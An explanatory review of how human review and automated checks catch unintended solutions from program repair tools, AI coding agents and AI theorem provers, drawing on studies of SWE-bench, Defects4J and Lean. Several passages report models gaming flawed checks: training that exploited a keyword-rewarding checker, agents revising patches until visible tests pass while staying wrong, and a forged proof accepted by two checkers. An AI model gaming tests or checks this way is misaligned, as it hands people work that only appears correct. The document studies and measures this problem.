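# How cheaply human review and automated checks catch unintended formal solutions

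## What has to be caught, and how to measure the catching

An unintended solution is a program, code change or proof that satisfies a formal requirement without doing what the person who wrote the requirement meant. Programmers have encountered such solutions for as long as they have written tests, and automation creates more opportunities for them. Automated program repair tools search for code changes that make failing tests pass. AI coding agents write and revise software while running its tests. Language models write mathematical proofs, and a computer checks every step. In each case, one program produces the solution, another accepts or rejects it, and a person has to decide whether to use it.

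The formal requirement may be a test suite, which is a list of inputs with the correct outcome for each. The computer runs the program on every listed input and accepts it if all the outcomes match. A logical specification covers all possible inputs, and the solver has to prove that the program meets it. For a sorting program, it might require that the output is in ascending order and holds the same items as the input, written in a language precise enough for proofs. A theorem statement has the same role in mathematics. Specifications and theorem statements are both formal statements, machine-readable versions of the behaviour to guarantee or the claim to prove. People write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, which contains a small program called the proof kernel that decides whether a proof is valid.

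The main check is the test suite, specification or proof checker the solver was trying to satisfy. A second check is any test, tool or reader that checks a solution after the main check has accepted it.

Suppose someone wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and supplies two tests: 7, 2, 5 should give 7, and 9, 4 should give 9. A function that returns the first item passes both, but wrongly returns 2 for the list 2, 7. In research on program repair, a plausible patch is a code change that passes all the tests available to the tool that made it, and an overfitting patch is a plausible patch that is wrong. A held-out test is one whose content and result the solver never saw while producing the solution. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, count a test as visible if its pass or fail verdict helps to choose the patch, even if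 its code stays hidden. A held-out test on the list 2, 7 would expose the first-item function, and so could a differential test. A differential test runs two programs on the same input and compares what they do. One of the two is often a reference solution, a trusted program that a person usually wrote.

Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes, meaning that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n. They instead type that for every n there is a number p such that, *if* p is prime, then p is greater than n. Choosing p = 4 makes this true for every n, because 4 is not prime and the condition never applies. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of a line or two, but that proof doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes. The typed statement is a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal original. It is also vacuous,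 meaning that it holds trivially. Contradictory assumptions make statements vacuous too, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found examples in published collections of Lean problems.

### Where acceptance and intent come apart

The two examples fail for different reasons. The theorem statement is wrong, while the tests are correct but incomplete, because they leave out every list whose largest number comes later. The remaining possibility is a faulty checker, which accepts a solution that does not meet even the requirement as written.

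A requirement can be wrong without containing a typing error. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, discusses a Lean proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and the AI had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it. Lean's kernel could not have detected this possible error or the existence of a harder version.

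Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no formal check can prove that a formal statement matches an informal question. Such a proof would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version matches the original. The regress stops only at an unaided human judgement. They take this point from a 1988 paper by James Fetzer on program verification. The argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but automated checks can still help. A tool can show that two assumptions contradict each other, and a language model can compare the two texts with a measurable error rate.

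Faulty checkers occur in both testing and proof. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on the PHP language in which the patched interpreter was part of the system that judged its own tests. Openwall (2026), an archive of security mailing lists, records that in July 2026 someone published a forged Lean proof about a famous open problem, and that both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker accepted it.

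Incomplete requirements are harder to see, because the missing requirement isn't written down for anyone to check. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, gives a hypothetical case in which an AI rewrites an encryption library. The new code passes every test, but its running time varies with the bits of the secret key, so an eavesdropper can learn them by timing it. A proof of constant running time would catch this, but only if someone had thought to require one. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* adds the boundary problem, which is that a verified core still has to exchange data with unverified databases, parsers and caches.

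Wrong requirements and incomplete ones are hard to separate, because a requirement with a missing condition can be called either. The remedies are easier to tell apart. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing problem statements does not fix a bug in the kernel, and that restricting what a proof may use does not restore a missing hypothesis.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the main check's own log can't be used to detect unintended solutions in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where developers train a language model on the verdicts of an automatic checker. Suppose two situations have identical verdicts, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Only the verdicts feed back into training, so the training record has the same probability distribution in both. A monitor that reads only that record must raise the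 alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, and the missing information has to come from a second check.

### What a pass is worth

A second check can err by accepting an unintended solution (false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one (false rejection). Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are good. Recall is the share of good solutions that the check accepts. Either number is easy to raise on its own. For example, a check that accepts everything has perfect recall. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that filtered code fixes with generated tests and reached a precision of 47.8% at a recall of 20%. For every 100 good fixes, the filter accepted 20, along with about 22 bad ones.

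Precision depends on more than the check. Let g be the share of good solutions among those that arrive, t the rate at which the check accepts good ones (its recall), and f the rate at which it accepts bad ones. It accepts a share t × g + f × (1 − g) of everything, an expression that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses for solvers that make many attempts. So:

precision = (t × g) / (t × g + f × (1 − g))

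Take a check that accepts 90% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones, and give it 1,000 solutions.

| Good solutions among the 1,000 | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision | Good lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 98.8% | 90 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 1 |

Every row uses the same check, but a solution that passes is almost certainly good when the solver is reliable and probably still bad when the solver is poor. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, doesn't show this difference. When only 10 solutions in 1,000 are good, a check that rejects everything is useless but still 99% accurate.

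Solvers that keep retrying tend to move towards the bottom of the table. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when a solver passes only after N attempts at a problem, the expected chance that the pass is false rises with N, because a long run of failures is evidence of a low g. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) measured the effect with two language models on small programming problems. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and false positives grew more common among the rest. With a penalty for each false positive, further attempts soon brought diminishing and even negative returns. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that if a solver keeps trying until something passes, its reliability in the limit equals the check's precision.

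A check's t and f also depend on the task and on the model being checked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers, and between 42% and 65% on general science questions. Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong answers. One checker that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them had become stronger, so its f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A higher f lowers precision, but a stronger model also submits more correct answers, which raises it, so the net effect has to be measured.

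Training a model against a flawed check can do more damage than the check's average error rate suggests. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the keyword "python". The trained model's first answer was correct 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. Random errors did far less damage; in many experiments they mostly slowed learning. A false acceptance rate measured on a fixed set of solutions can therefore be badly misleading when the solver has been able to search for flaws in the check.

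Adding more checks helps, but by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two checks that each let through 10% of bad solutions together let through 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, together gave about as much evidence as two independent votes.

These calculations can only be done if someone knows which solutions are good. Often nobody does, and Wu and colleagues ask researchers to count the undecided cases separately instead of classifying them as good or bad.

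### Units of cost

The burden of a second check includes machine seconds, dollars, solutions that a person must read, specialist hours, and good solutions lost. These do not convert neatly into one another. In the table's row with 100 good solutions, a person without the check would read 1,000 solutions to find all 100, or ten for each good one. With the check, the person reads 180 and finds 90, or two for each, but the check uses some machine time and loses ten good solutions. Wu and colleagues observe that rejecting a correct patch matters little when an equivalent one comes next, and a great deal when it was the only one the tool found within its budget.

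Specialist hours need their own column because money can't always buy them. Most programmers can read a ten-line patch, but very few people can tell whether forty lines of Lean correctly state a conjecture about operator algebras.

### The "minor nuisance" hypothesis

Unintended solutions would be a minor nuisance if four premises held:

1. Second checks catch most of them.
2. Catching them costs little compared with producing the solution.
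3. The checks throw out few good solutions.
4. The ones that escape are rare and repairable.

Several writers have defended something close to this. Srivastava and Aggarwal go further in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), writing that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". De Moura grants that a solver can overfit any fixed set of tests but holds that "A proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker and expects the difficulty to move to the specification. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which covers AI in general and does not discuss formal proofs. They argue that a system that took commands too literally "would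 fail these earlier tests" long before anyone gave it consequential work. None of these writers argues for all four premises, so the full claim is a hypothesis that can't be attributed to any of them.

The remarks about proof checkers also miss the infinitely-many-primes example. Its solver tricked no one. It proved what it was given.

The opening evidence on the cost of catching unintended solutions is mixed. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything a reader must audit into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. Kallel and El Louadi measured an OpenAI release of ten machine-generated results and found 379 times as much proof as statement. But those statements introduced 218 new definitions, and a specialist has to compare each one with the standard meaning, whereas the Carleson project builds on Lean's shared library, Mathlib. De Moura thinks a specification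 is easier to write than the optimised code it governs, while *The Specification Spectrum* suggests that it takes more thought per line. Both can be true if the specification is short and dense. Auditing can also cost more than producing a solution. OpenAI reported less than $2,000 of computing per problem, and a few days of a specialist's time can cost more than that. As solutions get cheaper, the second premise gets harder to meet even if auditing costs stay the same.

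How many errors escape seems to depend heavily on the requirement the software is checked against. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), auditors tried to write software that satisfied a carefully built specification but that a reader would call wrong. They succeeded twice in 2,997 tries, although a failed try does not show that no such program exists. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker found patches that passed ordinary test suites but were known to be incorrect for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software issues. Whether an escaped error can be repaired depends on where it occurs. A team can correct a false entry in a problem collection in an afternoon. Heartbleed, a human-made bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, went unnoticed through two years of code review, exposed the private communications of millions of people and, by de Moura's account,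 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to fix.

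## Held-out tests and comparison with a reference solution

The most obvious second check is to run held-out tests. Program repair researchers were doing this by 2015, when *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* gave repair tools one set of tests and evaluated their patches on another. Wu and colleagues note that the study also found overfitting in patches by novice programmers, so the problem isn't limited to machines.

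People need time to write good held-out tests. A computer can generate thousands of new inputs in minutes, but each input also needs a correct output, which usually comes from running a reference solution.

### The procedure

Nobody changes the candidate after the solver finishes. A test generator produces inputs that reach the code in question. The computer runs the candidate and the reference solution on each input and records where their results differ. It leaves out inputs on which the reference gives varying results, for example because the output contains the current time. A person then reviews the remaining differences and decides which are errors.

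Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, give an example from DiffTGen, their tool for Java. A library function converts text to true or false, and "yes" gives true. A bug made it crash on "tru". A repair tool changed one condition, which stopped the crash, and every test passed. But the new condition no longer checked the first letter, so any three-character text ending in "es" returned true. DiffTGen tried "@es", and the patched function returned true while the developers' corrected version returned false. The search took under four minutes.

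Nobody needs long to decide that "@es" is not a yes. Most differences are harder to judge.

### Why a difference is not yet an error

In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), Ye, Martinez and Monperrus collected 638 patches that 14 repair tools had made for Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. They generated about 4.5 million random tests from the developers' fixes and ran them on the patches, a method they call RGT (random testing with ground truth).

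Earlier researchers had read 257 of these patches and labelled them correct. Sixteen of the 257 failed at least one random test. Ye and colleagues checked the sixteen by hand and concluded that ten were wrong. The researchers who had published those patches agreed in all ten cases. In two of them, the repair tool had inserted the right statement one or two lines too early. Ten of the generated inputs then made the program run out of memory, although the misplacement looks harmless when read.

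The other six were false alarms. In one, the generator had set an error tolerance to about −1,397, a meaningless value that the code didn't rule out. Another patch calculated a logarithm as 15.104412573075518, while the developers' fix looked up a stored value ending in 516. Two patches raised the same error as the reference, but from a different function. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining two false alarms to flaws in the developers' fixes. They think one of those two patches is arguably better than the developers' version because it reports an illegal value that the developers' version silently ignores.

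The reported false alarm rate is 6 in 257, or 2.3%. This understates how often the check wrongly flags solutions that differ from the reference, since 160 of the 257 patches were textually identical to the developers' fix and couldn't have behaved differently. Only 85 patches were correct and written differently from the fix, and the six false alarms among those give a rate of 7%. The rate for new solutions is probably closer to 7%, because they are rarely copies of the reference.

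A patch that behaves the same as the reference solution in testing can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues read the 81 patches that were written differently from the reference but had passed every random test, and found two more wrong ones. Both did the right checks in the wrong order, which matters only when an argument is missing, and the generated tests had not exposed the error.

Reading a patch is not a reliable substitute for running held-out tests or comparing it with a reference solution. Three repair tools produced the same patch for one Defects4J bug, and the first tool's authors labelled it correct, the second's overfitting and the third's unknown. A group of outside developers later called it overfitting. When Ye and colleagues wrote to the second and third teams, both changed their label to "correct".

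### What the classical checks caught

The random tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled overfitting. The rate varied widely between projects. For Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the tests caught only 9 of 37, because the generators had trouble building the complicated inputs a compiler needs and couldn't call its many private functions.

In Xin and Reiss's original evaluation, DiffTGen exposed 39 of 79 patches as incorrect. They describe the 79 only as likely to be incorrect, so this isn't quite a detection rate. When Ye and colleagues ran the tool on their 381 patches, it caught 143, or 38%. One reason for the gap between 143 and 274 is that DiffTGen compares output values and therefore misses patches that crash before they output anything. How the search time is divided also affects the result. In the original evaluation, thirty one-minute searches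 exposed 39 patches, while a single thirty-minute search exposed 27.

Both methods need the developers' fix. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they built theirs for researchers, who have that fix. Someone deciding whether to accept a new patch usually doesn't, because a trusted solution is what they are trying to get. The main exception is work that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as translating a program into another language or making it faster, where the old program can serve as the reference. For a bug fix, the old program is a reliable reference only for behaviour that was already correct. Wu and colleagues warn that tests derived from a buggy program can require the buggy behaviour.

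Two older tools are designed to work without a reference solution. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) introduced PATCH-SIM, which compares the patched program with the buggy one, on the assumption that a good patch hardly changes the runs that already passed and changes the failing ones a lot. PATCH-SIM caught 62 of 110 wrong patches and rejected none of 29 correct ones. Zero in 29 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tool that rejects nearly 10% of good patches would still accept all 29 about one time in twenty. On 194 patches by human developers, PATCH-SIM rejected 16, or 8.2%. In ten of those cases, the program behaved almost exactly as before but executed different statements, for example by calling another function that does the same job.

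Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues built the other tool, Opad, for C programs (*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, 2017). It runs programs on randomly altered inputs and rejects a patch if the patched version crashes or mishandles memory where the buggy version did not. Opad caught 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%), but 248 of the 427 were attempts to fix one bug in an image library, and it caught all of those. It caught 73 of the 179 patches for other bugs (41%). When the PATCH-SIM researchers adapted the idea to Java, which already prevents most memory errors, it caught none of their 110 wrong patches at first and three when they added more tests.

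Opad also rejected the correct patches for three bugs, while keeping those for ten others. In one case, the buggy program had always stopped before reaching an obsolete line of code. The correct patch let it continue to that line, where it crashed. Yang and colleagues reported this second bug and the developers fixed it, so detecting the crash was useful even though Opad was wrong to reject the patch.

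Such losses can cancel out the benefit. The repair tool SPR found correct patches for 11 bugs on its own. It found them for 12 with Opad's crash check, but for only 10 when the memory checks were also switched on.

| Check | Needs a reference? | Wrong patches caught | Good patches rejected | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGT | Yes | 274 of 381 | 6 of 257 | about 26 minutes per patch |
| DiffTGen | Yes | 39 of 79 | 0 of 10 | about 7 minutes per patch |
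| PATCH-SIM | No | 62 of 110 | 0 of 29 by repair tools, 16 of 194 by developers | 5 to 10 minutes per patch |
| Opad | No | 321 of 427 | those for 3 of 13 bugs | two hours or more per bug to generate inputs |

The rows cover different sets of patches, so they can't be used to rank the checks. The only direct comparison is small, with 20 overfitting patches on which both RGT and PATCH-SIM were tested. RGT caught 18 of them, and PATCH-SIM caught 10, including the two that RGT missed.

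Machine time was not the obstacle, because almost 90% of RGT's time went into generating tests, which anyone can reuse on the next patch for the same bug. Using tests from earlier research, Ye and colleagues needed 2.4 minutes per patch and still caught 219 of the 381.

### Coding agents

The classical tools made tiny changes. Every patch in Xin and Reiss's evaluation altered a single statement. AI coding agents work from a plain-English description and may change several files, which leaves much more room for differences that nobody can classify.

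Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues. An agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood at the time. The benchmark's main check is already a held-out one, because it runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix and that the agent has not seen.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues ran all the other test files in each project, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) caused failures. This is about as little work as a second check can take, because the tests already existed. They only had to exclude the ones that check coding style, such as stray spaces at the ends of lines.

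PatchDiff shows a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and tells it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each such test 20 times on each version to filter out differences that arise by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of these had passed the wider developer tests. Searching specifically for differences seems to help. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56 and two general-purpose test generators found none, although the general tools also failed to produce any tests for most of the patches.

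Next, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that had been rejecting valid points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The agent's patch switched off that check in the affected mode, so the library stopped rejecting valid points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had passed every developer test in the project.

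In a typical undecided case, a plotting library could not save certain figures to disk. The agent's patch drops a figure's link to its window when saving and leaves it empty after reloading, while the developers' version keeps the link usable. The person who requested the fix asked only for saving to work and didn't specify what should happen to the link. Reviewers would have to ask that person whether the agent's patch is acceptable, because they can't determine it from the code.

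Because 51 cases are undecided, it is unclear how well PatchDiff would work as an automatic filter. If the 77 are typical of the 260, rejecting every patch that differs from the reference would remove between 74 and 246 wrong patches and lose between 14 and 186 good ones. Counting only the certain errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all 877 patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

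A benchmark can also misjudge patches by misreading test results. *UTBoost* (2025) describes errors in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. Wu and colleagues report that fixing this program alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified and 64 for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection that overlaps with it. Anyone who relies on automatic verdicts should occasionally check the raw logs. *UTBoost* also added tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose existing tests it found insufficient.

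*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its system finds the lines of code that a fix affects and has a language model write tests for any lines the existing tests never reach. It then has a model write faulty versions of the developers' fix that still pass the tests, and adds tests to catch them. The system produced stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

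Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches semantically incorrect, which is a stronger claim than a failed test can support. Their main example is an issue in Django, a popular web framework, that asked for a different way of passing a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left that step out, and they fail if the password is a number. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention numerical passwords. Many programmers would still call this a bug, and some would call it an unstated requirement. The 19.8% includes an unknown number of such cases.

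The figure would also have to be measured again for newer models. The agent in second place ran on a November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro, and much stronger models have appeared since. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests of SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult collection, about as often as those of SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that weak tests won't disappear as the problems get harder.

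Tests that separate good patches from bad ones are hard to write, even for a machine. Developers often judge a new test by whether it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, also runs generated tests on many other attempted patches. The best configuration met the usual standard on 59% of 619 tasks, but it judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. The gap is large, although the second standard is strict because a single mistake on a task counts as failure.

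### Tests that reject good work

Stronger tests can reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues report that, before the main evaluation, the *SWE-ABS* researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to particular details of the developers' fix. Such a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never specified. The researchers loosened or removed these tests, which their system had missed despite having one step that looks for over-specific tests and another that checks whether harmless rewrites of the fix still pass.

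This kind of fault is also common in human-written tests. Developers write tests to confirm their own fix, and nobody else's solution has to pass them. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that found 10% of the issue descriptions lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string.

OpenAI has audited both of the larger benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it picked 138 tasks on which its models had performed inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Wu and colleagues report that the engineers found tests that accepted only one implementation and tests for features that the issue never mentioned. Because OpenAI selected tasks with inconsistent results, the audit doesn't show how common such faults are among all 500 tasks.

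The later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

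Some of the broken tasks reject correct work because their tests require details that the description leaves out. Others have lax tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose lax tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. The agents found most of the broken tasks, but they were less likely than the engineers to notice what a test fails to check, which is the fault that lets unintended solutions through.

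The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a model passes 80% of the tasks and 30% are broken, at least one task in ten must be both broken and passed. On those tasks, either the tests were too lax or the model's solution happened to match details it hadn't been given, so a pass is not reliable evidence that the model can solve the task.

The reviews alone took five engineers for each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 readings. That would be far too much work for checking a single patch. But a repaired test can also check every later patch to the same code, so the work can be spread over many patches in a benchmark or a long-lived project, though not in a one-off request.

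### When a check stops being held out

A held-out test that catches a bad patch can be given to the solver for another attempt. Xin and Reiss did this with the 39 patches that DiffTGen had exposed. The repair tools then produced no patch for 36 of the 39 bugs. This was mostly the right result, since for 33 of those bugs the tool could not have produced a correct patch. One bug got correct patches, along with some wrong ones. The new tests were useful, but once they became part of the main check, they could no longer serve as independent evidence about the next patch.

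*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a language model can revise its code against visible tests. The study used TDD-Bench Verified, which contains 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an existing system called Agentless wrote a patch, and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue description. The developers' tests stayed hidden. If a patch failed the generated test, a model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times.

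With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first attempt, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden evaluation. After revision, 251 patches passed the generated test, and 64 of them (25.5%) failed the hidden evaluation. With GPT-4o, hidden evaluation failures among patches that passed the generated test rose from 58 of 176 (33.0%) to 71 of 198 (35.9%) after revision.

The rise is only three or four percentage points because it averages the new patches with a much larger number of old ones. Revision brought Claude 22 additional visible passes, of which 14 were wrong. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 were wrong. Claude's visible passes were right nearly four times in five at the first attempt, but those gained through revision were right only about one time in three. Claude's net gain was five correct patches, because one of the eight correct new passes replaced a patch that was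 already correct, and two patches on other tasks went from right to wrong.

One of their examples concerns how Django displays stored data in its administration pages. The issue was that a value appeared with single quotation marks where the JSON data format requires double ones. The generated test checked one such value, and the revised patch passed by converting it correctly. But for data that can't be written as JSON, the patch displayed the placeholder for an empty field, whereas the developers' test requires the data to appear in its original form.

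The higher failure rate may have causes other than revision. The revised patches were for tasks the model had already got wrong once, so those tasks were probably harder to begin with. The generated tests were also weak evidence. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), which introduced e-Otter++, reports that e-Otter++'s tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix for 63% of these tasks. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate faulty tests from faulty patches. Whatever the cause, a pass that came after several rounds of revision deserves much less trust from a reviewer than one that came at once.

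Hiding the text of the test doesn't solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed, but 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing patches were still wrong, as were 11 of GPT-4o's 16. This supports Wu and colleagues' decision to count a test as visible if the model learns its result.

Finally, they gave the models the developers' own tests for the issue, which is roughly what a requester does by writing good acceptance tests in advance. Far fewer accepted patches were wrong, but 13 of 223 for Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o (11.3%) still broke something else in the project. Only the older tests for the rest of the program, which were not used in the revision, caught them.

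## Automatic patch filters compared with picking at random

An automatic patch filter labels each plausible patch from a repair tool as correct or overfitting, so that a person only has to read the ones it keeps. It uses only the faulty program, its existing tests and the patches, because someone with a new bug usually doesn't have a trusted solution or the developers' tests for the fix. PATCH-SIM and Opad were early filters of this kind.

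Filters make mistakes and take time to run. To be worth using, a filter should lead a developer to a correct patch sooner than reading the patches in random order would.

### What the filters measure

Static filters examine the code without running it. Some measure how closely the patched code resembles the buggy code, on the assumption that a correct fix changes little. Others look for suspicious edits, such as deleting a conditional statement or adding an early exit from a function. A more recent approach uses a language model to measure how natural a patch looks. The model assigns each word or symbol in the patch a probability p, and the filter averages −log p over the patch. The filter treats a patch with a low average as more likely to be correct because it resembles code people commonly write.

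Dynamic filters run the program. PATCH-SIM compares runs before and after the patch, and Opad looks for new crashes and memory errors. The later tools Invalidator and FIXCHECK add further tests and runtime checks. Most dynamic filters assume that a correct patch does not change behaviour unrelated to the bug.

Researchers build a learned filter by training a classifier on patches that people have already labelled. ODS, by Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019), describes a patch by 202 features, such as the operators and variables it changes, and combines many decision trees to classify it. ODS avoids the slowest part of PATCH-SIM, which is compiling the program and running several tests. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to classify the patch instead.

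All these signals are indirect, and Song and Oh (2025) show the problem with two patches in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*. A function in a charting library exited without collecting legend entries whenever there was data to collect them from. The correct patch changes "not equal" to "equal" in one condition, so that the function exits early only when data is missing. The other patch makes the same edit in a different function and causes a crash, because that function now tries to get an object's mean only when the object doesn't exist. ODS rejected both patches, which look alike. PATCH-SIM also rejected the correct one, because the patch sends tests that already passed down a different branch. That was the only correct patch the repair tool had found for the bug.

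### Reading patches in random order

Suppose there are N plausible patches for a bug, K of them correct, and a developer reads n of them in random order. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n patches from N, and C(N − K, n) of these choices contain no correct patch. So:

P(at least one correct patch) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

If two of ten patches are correct, the chance that n readings miss both is (10 − n)(9 − n)/90. The chance of finding a correct patch is therefore 77.8% after five readings, 86.7% after six, 93.3% after seven and 97.8% after eight. The developer needs six readings for 85% confidence and eight for 95%. With N patches, K of them correct, the first correct patch turns up after (N + 1)/(K + 1) readings on average, which is 3.7 here.

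Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, proposed random picking as a baseline after running ten repair tools on Defects4J. The tools produced a median of two plausible patches per bug. The researchers concluded that a developer usually needs to consider only two patches to find a fix or establish that there is none, and that overfitting "might not be as bad as previously thought".

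Older evidence supports the same conclusion. PraPR is a repair tool that edits compiled Java code and ranks each patch by how strongly the test failures suggest a fault in the line it changes. In *Practical Program Repair via Bytecode Mutation* (2018), the first genuine fix had an average rank of 2.3 or 3.6 among the plausible patches, depending on how many kinds of edit the tool could try. Most developers are willing to review that many patches. In a survey for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), 72% of participants favoured reviewing no more than five.

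But some lists can be very long even when the median is two patches. The mean in Petke and colleagues' data was 6.71. Both figures are for a single tool, so someone who runs several tools has to read the patches from all of them.

### Six filters on realistic patches

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, compared six filters with random picking. Their study shares four authors with Petke's, so it is not an independent test of her argument. Earlier evaluations often pooled patches from tools with different time limits, or added human-written fixes to get more correct examples. Williams and colleagues used only patch sets in which every tool had the same machine and time limit, so that the share of correct patches would match what a developer would see.

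The classical set has 819 patches (129 correct and 690 overfitting) that ten older repair tools produced for 92 Defects4J bugs. The other set has 170 patches (63 correct and 107 overfitting) that RepairLLaMA, a language model adapted for repair, produced for 50 bugs.

The filters' speeds differed by a factor of several hundred. A learned classifier by Tian and colleagues took 0.9 seconds per patch, while Invalidator took 186 seconds on the classical set and 326 on the RepairLLaMA set. MIPI, a static filter, took about a second but crashed on more than half of the classical patches, so Williams and colleagues left it out of the remaining comparisons.

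No filter did well at both keeping correct patches and catching wrong ones. On the classical set, Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but caught only 35% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect caught 87% of the wrong ones but kept only 45% of the correct ones. A naturalness filter kept 54% of the correct patches and caught 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as a coin toss.

About 16% of the classical patches were correct, compared with 40% of those LLM4PatchCorrect accepted and 21% of those Invalidator accepted. Tian's classifier kept 27% of the correct patches and caught 71% of the wrong ones, so about 15% of the patches it accepted were correct, which is no better than picking at random. On the RepairLLaMA patches, no filter's verdicts correlated with the true labels significantly better than random guesses would.

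Simple combinations of Invalidator and LLM4PatchCorrect probably wouldn't achieve much, although the two err in opposite directions and Williams and colleagues suggest trying to combine them. The dynamic filters kept nearly every correct patch that a learned filter kept, and the learned filters caught most of the wrong patches that a dynamic filter caught. Requiring a patch to pass both kinds of filter would therefore give results close to those of the learned filter alone, while accepting a patch that passes either would give results close to those of the dynamic filter alone.

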